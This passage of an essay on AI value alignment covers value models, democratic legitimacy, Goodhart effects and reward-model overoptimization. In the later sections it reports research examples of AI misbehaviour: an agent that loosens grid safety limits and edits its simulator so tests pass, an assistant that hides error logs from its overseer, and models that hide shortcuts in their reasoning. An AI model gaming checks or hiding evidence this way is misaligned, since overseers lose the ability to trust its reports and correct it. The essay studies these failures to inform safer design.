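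Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for "thick" models of value, which represent both what people want and why. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Working out what she would prefer with full information doesn't solve this, because someone has to decide what counts as full information, and preferences alone can't settle that. A thick model would separate values from addictions and fads, and would record how values support one another, as when someone values honesty because it creates trust. Edelman and colleagues compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

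### Are preferences at least neutral?

Most AI researchers have not taken this advice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79 percent neither define nor describe values, although 90 percent treat them as measurable and 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in. These figures are rough, since two reviewers of the same paper agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether it defined value. The sample also probably includes too many researchers who train AI on people's preferences, because every paper cites at least one of four influential works, most of which are about that method.

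Researchers may have a good reason to leave values undefined, because deciding which of people's reasons are genuine values means taking sides. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian can all say which of two societies they prefer without a researcher making that decision first. Smart and colleagues quote a 2018 paper in which Leike and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". Someone also has to write a grammar of values, and that person might classify someone else's religious duty as social pressure.

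Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences aren't neutral either, because a researcher can ask about only a few of the infinitely many possible comparisons. To find out whether Tom values integrity, she has to know that a choice between honesty and kindness is relevant. If she never asks about languages, the minority's strongest concern won't appear in her results.

The researcher also has to decide which preferences to count. Suppose only 15 percent of the population would benefit from society F, mainly by getting the jobs that the minority loses. Another 65 percent would gain nothing but favor F because they dislike hearing the minority's language. The remaining 20 percent oppose F, and half of them speak the majority language and oppose it out of sympathy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about how other people should live or be treated. If the researcher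 leaves out the hostile 65 percent, F loses by 15 to 20. But sympathy for the minority is also a preference about other people, and if she leaves out the sympathetic 10 percent as well, F wins by 15 to 10.

None of these three counts is neutral between the moral outlooks involved. Still, the defence has some force, because others can redo the count with different rules if a researcher publishes the rankings, but not if she records only the values she considers legitimate.

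### Who may decide

Gabriel doubts that anyone who found the true moral theory could persuade everybody of it, because reasonable people disagree about how to live, so he looks for a fair way to choose principles. One option is to rely on principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone equal access to public service in their country, which counts strongly against society F. Another option is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or their own moral beliefs. People who didn't know their first language would have a strong reason to reject F. Gabriel's third option is democratic discussion and voting, which could show that people endorse the principles, though people who already know their first language might vote for F.

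In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that predicting what a community would decide can't replace its making the decision. Their subject is who should choose the questions that scientists study, and they imagine an AI that understands human values perfectly. They argue that even if it chose exactly what the public would have chosen, it would bypass the deliberation through which a community decides what it cares about. They compare this to announcing the winner of an election because a machine has predicted the result with certainty. They would welcome an AI that adds up preferences and makes proposals, provided people set the standards for judging the proposals, can say why they accept one, and keep the power to refuse.

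A scenario survey is more like the prediction than the election, since respondents weren't told that their answers would decide anything. Even if a real vote also favoured society F, the minority would gain something from it, because a public campaign would give them a chance to persuade people and make particular politicians answerable for the result.

A public process's authority depends on what happens to its results. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish six levels of authority in *Democratic AI is Possible*. They developed these levels for decisions about AI, but the levels also fit the ministry.

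| Level | Role of the public process | If the result favours society F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The ministry decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice | The ministry may ignore it |
| 2 | Makes a full decision, which the authority can change or veto under set rules | F goes ahead unless the ministry uses its veto |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The ministry must carry out F if this is legal and feasible |
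| 4 | Also starts automatically under set conditions | The same, and any plan to close schools triggers a new process |
| 5 | Also controls how and when to hold such processes | Public bodies that check one another decide whether F comes to a vote |

Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because binding an authority to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can be risky. At level 3, the minority's protection depends on the word "legal". If the constitution bans discrimination, the ministry can't carry out society F. Otherwise, a fair, informed and binding process could still close the schools.

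Landemore and co-author Audrey Tang have a different reason for wanting a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. They compare the race between companies and countries to a stag hunt, a problem from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter chases a hare only after losing faith in the others. Landemore and Tang think most companies and countries would likewise prefer a shared slowdown if they could trust their rivals. Such trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Inspectors hired by an AI company to apply the company's own risk limits can't reassure a rival government, but an assembly independent of companies and governments might.

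However, being trusted by rivals does not give a witness the right to decide for everyone else. Random selection would give each person an equal chance of taking part, which is a better claim to that right than a company has. But an assembly of 1,000 people would have about one member for every 8 million people on Earth. A language community of one million would have about an 88 percent chance of having no member, in which case its interests would depend on members from outside the community or on separate protections.

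Johannes Himmelreich opposes the general call for more public participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He argues that the call doesn't respond to a real need for legitimacy, and that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions and use up resources in ways that lead to injustice. They could also have moral blind spots of their own. His objection about legitimacy seems weaker for society F than for a chatbot's tone, since closing schools is clearly an exercise of state power. His objection about duplication seems stronger for F, because the country already has a parliament that can debate it and courts that can stop it. But many decisions about AI affect more than one country, and no global parliament exists to make them.

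### The same 80 percent, different verdicts

The survey result for society F leads to different conclusions depending on the view.

| View | Is F better than G? | May the ministry bring F about? |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Only if the gains outweigh the losses, counting everyone equally | Needs a separate argument |
| Yudkowsky | Depends on what people would want after extrapolation | Only if the wish for F stays strong and opposition doesn't |
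| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | The survey is only evidence | Not if the minority can reasonably object |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | Depends on which values people judge wiser | Needs a separate argument |
| Gabriel | People may reasonably disagree | Only under principles chosen fairly |
| Heidari and Mohseni | A matter for public deliberation | Not because of the survey alone |
| Himmelreich | Needs a separate argument | Existing institutions should decide |

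More evidence would resolve some of these disagreements but not others. If the minority's losses turned out to be far larger than the majority's gains, for example, Railton's standard would also count against society F. But if parliament adopted F after two years of open debate and the courts allowed it, the public would have deliberated and decided, as Heidari and Mohseni require, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard would still rule F out because the teacher's objection would be as reasonable as before.

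A change can also meet Railton's standard but fail Heidari and Mohseni's. Suppose that an earlier government closed the minority's schools and 80 percent of the population now want them back. An AI predicts this and reopens the schools without asking anyone. The change is an improvement by Railton's standard, because the teacher gets her job back and hardly anyone loses anything. By Heidari and Mohseni's standard, the AI has still made a choice that belonged to the public.

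## Handing the objective to a powerful optimizer

Suppose people openly debate whether a machine should pursue the objective inferred from their answers, and decide that it should. The machine must then score futures that no respondent saw. The fullest proposal for doing this starts from the will matrix, which has a row for each person and a column for each item.

An entry w(i,j) records how well item j fits what person i wants. A second table, m(j,k), records how well item j fits k, a possible state of the world. To estimate how much person i would want that state, Konya and colleagues multiply the two and add up the results over all the items:

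score of state k for person i = Σ w(i,j) × m(j,k)

For example, Maria's entry might be 0.8 for "most adults work about fifteen hours a week" and −0.3 for "a national agency decides which machines anyone may build". Society A fits both items perfectly, so m is 1 for each. Its score for her is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A society with a longer working week and no agency might have an m of 0.5 for the first item and 0 for the second, and would then score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

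Most of w would have to be guessed. Konya and colleagues imagine that every person alive contributes one item and can judge an item in ten seconds. If everyone judged items nonstop for a year, they would fill 0.04 percent of the matrix. Software could estimate some of the missing entries, as it did in the New York wiki survey, though probably less well for unusual wishes.

Konya and colleagues require that the effect of each answer be clear. For example, one button could make an item more likely to come true, another could make it less likely, and a third could have no effect. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers A to B, and knows that a powerful machine will act on the total, may claim to hate B to give their preference more weight.

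The sum treats items one at a time, so it can't represent Maria's wish for one institution in each region. It also counts a wish again each time someone words it differently. If 900 people submit some version of "lower taxes" and one person submits "the police never torture anyone", lower taxes could add 900 times as much to everyone's score as preventing torture.

The bigger difficulty is m, because people can supply only w. Maria knows how much she wants neighbours to be friends, but whether they would be friends in a society that has never existed has to be forecast with a model of the world. Even a flawless survey would not correct errors in that model.

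### Why search magnifies errors

A measure good enough for choosing among a few options can still fail when a powerful optimizer searches for the option that scores highest. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Suppose that each option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we pick two options at random, the one with the higher score is truly better 75 percent of the time. The averages below show what happens when an optimizer picks the highest-scoring option from a larger set.

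| Options searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winning option is worth only half its score, because a high score is as likely to come from a lucky error as from real value. A wider search increases the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but it also increases the true value, so in this example searching more widely leads to more disappointment but not to harm.

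The result is much worse if huge errors are more common. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among 1,000 options, the largest error will probably exceed 20, while nearly all the true values lie between −3 and 3. The optimizer therefore usually picks the option with the largest error, and the true value of the option it picks is only about 0.1 on average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed (roughly, extreme errors are not very rare), an optimizer that selects for higher and higher scores ends up with options no better than average. If extreme errors are rare enough and true value has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores keeps increasing the true value.

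Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs that use people's comparisons to score a chatbot's answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, even when they searched for the highest-scoring strings of text. This is reassuring about those two models, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they point out that heavy tails are common elsewhere. A model of the world could easily be accurate about familiar societies and wildly wrong about a few strange ones. It might give a top rating for contentment to a society that keeps everyone sedated.

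Limiting how much any item can add to the score would prevent unlimited errors, but it wouldn't help if the highest-scoring futures were the harmful ones.

### Experiments with chatbots

AI developers can observe these effects because they can optimize a chatbot against a reward model and check the results. The classic experiments are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring people's real preferences at every stage would have taken too many answers, so a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for people. The researchers trained other reward models on its choices and then optimized chatbots to score well on those. The gold-standard score rose at first, but eventually fell as optimization continued. A simple curve describes this:

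R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in true score and d measures how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at about 5 when d is 20 and falls to zero when d is about 55.

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits those methods well, with GPT-4 as the judge. A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes.

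More comparisons help, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true values follow a normal curve, the average gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true values, M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all options that suit a given request, and K is a limit on how far optimization may go. Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model again standing in for people. The best achievable gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, and the pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the comparisons.

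The formula gives a rough ceiling on what a larger survey of futures could achieve. The ceiling is about 5.0 standard deviations if 3,000 people each judge 50 pairs, every option is eligible and K is unlimited. If everyone on Earth spends a year answering, as Konya and colleagues imagine, it is about 8.8, even if they all want the same things. The formula also implies that K should grow only about as fast as log(pM), because optimizing harder than the data can support risks exploiting errors.

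All of these experiments are easier than the real task. In the experiments, the judge reads the same text as the model that learns from it, so nothing important is hidden from either. In the real task, people compare societies using short descriptions that leave out nearly everything about them.

### Ruining what the list leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study objectives that include only some of the things people care about. Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value of a state is the sum of the four. Attention and space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximize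 only those. If the site starts with plenty of variety and well-being, the result might look like this:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Variety | Well-being | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The machine improves the site at first, because revenue and engagement were too low. But it continues past the best point. It can raise its score by giving up more variety or well-being as long as any remains, so it drives both to their minimum.

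Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, every incomplete objective of this kind eventually makes things worse, whatever the designers put on the list. The first condition is roughly that a world changed too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each additional unit of a good adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, than the one before. The second is that something missing from the list can fall low enough to do serious damage.

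Society A could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the survey covers working hours, equal shares and safe machines, but not emigration. The engineers who maintain the machines could earn more abroad, and whenever one leaves, the others have to work longer. An optimizer that can close the border will do so, because this shortens the working week and worsens nothing else it measures. The resulting society fits every item in the survey perfectly, but nobody may leave it. Respondents who chose A probably took open borders for granted.

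If emigration had no effect on working hours or anything else on the list, the optimizer would have no reason to interfere with it. And if a constitution the optimizer couldn't change guaranteed the right to leave, emigration could not fall to a disastrous level. So leaving something off the list is dangerous only when the optimizer can gain by sacrificing it and nothing else protects it.

Once someone notices the closed border, the researcher can add emigration to the list. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that designers can usually repair any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In their example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective rewards few outages and good results on simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when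 a sensor reading crosses a limit and equipment shuts down for protection, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes improve the agent's score but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

They also calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain, if it judges only outcomes and a very capable optimizer pursues it. The minimum is

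(1/p) × D

where p is the best average chance of achieving any particular outcome by aiming for it, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. An objective that identifies one safe outcome is useless if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so it also has to identify alternatives. If only one outcome in a million is possible, and nobody knows in advance which, the objective has to cover about a million of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that an objective might need millions or billions of outcomes. For comparison, if every answer in the imaginary year of full-time surveying were a yes or a no, humanity would produce about 3,000 terabytes.

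But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. People's values are more general than that. Someone who opposes torture, for example, opposes it in countless futures. Marklund and colleagues respond by grouping similar outcomes into clusters, and argue that this doesn't reduce the amount of information required if the outcomes in each cluster are either all possible or all impossible. That is plausible for small clusters, but less so for a large one such as all societies in which nobody starves, because at least one of them is nearly always possible. However, those societies differ enormously in other ways, and the theorem requires all the outcomes in a cluster to be equally good. The terabytes are therefore best seen as an illustration of the problem, since the amount of information an objective needs depends on how far people's values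 generalise.

### What respondents cannot see

An optimizer that shows people the futures it finds and lets them judge may still learn the wrong objective. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country few people hear about. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world as high as a similar one without a genocide. In other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may learn from these rankings only that people don't want mass graves in the news.

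People want strangers to be happy, not merely to look happy in photos. Wentworth thinks there is a more basic difficulty. People's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, friendships and other people's feelings, most of which they infer from what they see and hear. An AI might have a more accurate picture that divides the world up differently. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, nothing in the AI's picture corresponds to what she cares about. Freedom is a less extreme case, but someone still has to decide which facts about society A count as freedom before anyone can fill in the freedom column of m.

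Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what an AI learns from people who see only part of what it does. In one example, an assistant installs software and a person judges its work by reading a log. The assistant can hide error messages, and if the person isn't suspicious enough when the log shows no errors, training on her answers will teach it to hide them. They call this deceptive inflation. To prove that it did the work, another assistant might fill the log with details she doesn't want, which they call overjustification. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the person isn't truly the best, it must involve at least one of the two.

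A machine governing society A to maximize annual public ratings would have similar incentives. It could keep unrest out of the yearly report, or spend the hospital budget on inspectors to show how well the hospitals work.

Researchers could try to correct for what people can't see. If they know exactly what a person would believe after each observation, they can sometimes work backwards from her answers to what she values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations, and the corrected method found the best behaviour in three of them, once by luck. In other cases, even unlimited comparisons leave several possible goals, some of which would reward hiding errors. This ambiguity adds to the earlier difficulty of separating preferences from mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach by modelling which features of a situation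 people think about and what they believe about each, but researchers still have to get those beliefs roughly right.

Penalizing visible evidence of bad behaviour can make matters worse, because a model penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning may learn to hide them and keep taking them.

An optimizer that writes the descriptions has even more influence over the answers. It doesn't have to lie, since in the experiment on AI and the environment, different selections of true facts moved people 50 points apart. It can also search for the description that wins the most support. If wording typically shifts support for a future by 3 percentage points, up or down, the best of 1,000 descriptions would add about 10 points without changing the future. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a sequel to Wentworth's post, uses the name "siren worlds" for options that result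 from optimizing for what looks good to people.

The optimizer could also change the respondents. If its goal is for the people of 2060 to approve of their society, it can either improve the society or raise children to expect very little. Basing the goal on what people want today removes this incentive, but makes the optimizer ignore everything people learn later. A compromise would be to count a change of mind only if it came about in a way that people had approved beforehand, such as open debate with access to critics. Researchers would then need a different set of comparisons to find out which influences people accept on their own opinions.

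### Asking less of the comparisons

People could use the same data without giving a machine a complete objective. The simplest way is a veto, where the machine proposes a plan that goes ahead only if people prefer it to carrying on as they are. This requires only one comparison per plan, but people must judge the actual plan, from a description the machine doesn't control. The risk also grows with the number of proposals. If people wrongly approve one harmful plan in a thousand, a machine that submits 5,000 harmful plans will almost certainly get at least one through.

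A constraint rules out a whole class of futures in advance, such as those where people may not emigrate. To set one, researchers need to know which features nearly everyone rejects whatever comes with them, but not how strongly people prefer one acceptable future to another. A conjoint experiment could test whether closed borders are such a feature by pairing them with higher and higher incomes. But an optimizer will also consider futures that barely satisfy the constraint. It might allow emigration but charge ten years' wages for a passport, so the constraint has to describe what people need as well as what the law permits.

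The machine could also treat the comparisons as evidence about what people want, while remaining uncertain about it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described a version of this in 2016, now called an assistance game, in which a machine acts on a person's goals without complete information about them and learns more from what the person does. Suppose closing the border is worth 10 units if people don't mind and −200 if they do, leaving it open is worth 0, and the machine assigns a 90 percent probability to people not minding. The average for closing it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the machine should leave the border open. If it can ask people first, which subtracts 1 unit, and close the border only if they don't mind, the average is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

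The machine needs the right amount of doubt about what people want. If no survey question mentioned borders and the machine is certain that people don't care about them, it will close the border without asking. The comparisons therefore have to come with honest estimates of what they leave uncertain, including the possibility that they miss something important. The machine also needs a reasonable account of how people make mistakes, or it will misread their answers.

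Another option is to optimize less. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human planners might write, and picks one at random from the top tenth by score. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, the quantilizer will choose a disastrous plan at most ten times in a million, even if those plans score highest, in which case a full optimizer would always choose one. In the selection example with normal errors, the quantilizer's choice would be worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for the best-scoring of 1,000.

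The comparisons then need to be right only about ordinary plans, which are the easiest to describe and the closest to people's experience. But the collection itself has to be mostly safe, and small risks add up. After 10,000 such choices, the chance of at least one disaster could be almost 10 percent. AI developers more often restrain a chatbot by penalizing its average distance from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, because a chatbot can behave normally almost all the time and very rarely give an answer with an enormous, undeserved score. A quantilizer, by contrast, limits how much more likely each plan can become.

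Marklund and colleagues also find that even if an objective contains very little information about what people want, a suitably limited optimizer can use it to do better than a machine that acts without any information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It doesn't specify how much to limit a given machine, so people may have to find that out by starting cautiously.

People can also keep revising the goal. In the website example, the designers could ask for more revenue and engagement at first, since the site lacks those most. When all four amounts reach 5, an extra unit of each matters equally, and the designers could tell the machine to stop at the best possible total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revisions like this can guarantee improvement if each step is small and the machine doesn't waste resources. Revising the goal this way is much easier for respondents than ranking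 whole societies, because they only have to say which change to their present situation matters most.

People have to notice problems in time, and the machine must not change the world faster than they can respond. It also must not interfere with the surveys. A yearly survey would be frequent enough for a machine that adjusts the length of the working week, but too slow for one that could close the border and rewrite the constitution in an afternoon. Some steps, such as letting a language die out, can't be undone after the next survey.

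Finally, the comparisons could help people choose a society that leaves them well placed to make later choices. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues against aiming for an ideal society, because past generations' ideals often look terrible to their descendants. He also thinks solving one urgent problem at a time is not enough when superintelligent AI could bring many at once. He proposes aiming for a "viatopia", a society on track for an extremely good future even if nobody yet knows what that future is. It might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and public debates in which better arguments tend to win.

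A researcher can look for such conditions without deciding between societies A and B. She could ask people who prefer A and people who prefer B whether they want free elections, the right to emigrate and the chance to reverse the decision after twenty years. If both groups do, she has found something worth protecting without merging their rankings. But whether a society is on track for an excellent future is a forecast, like the entries of m, and people's agreement can't establish it. Delay also harms people who are ill or poor now, and they may not want to wait while others reflect.

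MacAskill's list also contains a conflict, since he wants to keep many futures possible but wants the institutions that do this to be hard to overturn. A machine that maximized the number of open options might watch everyone constantly to stop anyone from closing one off. Comparisons could show how much surveillance people would accept to keep their choices open, if the descriptions mentioned it.
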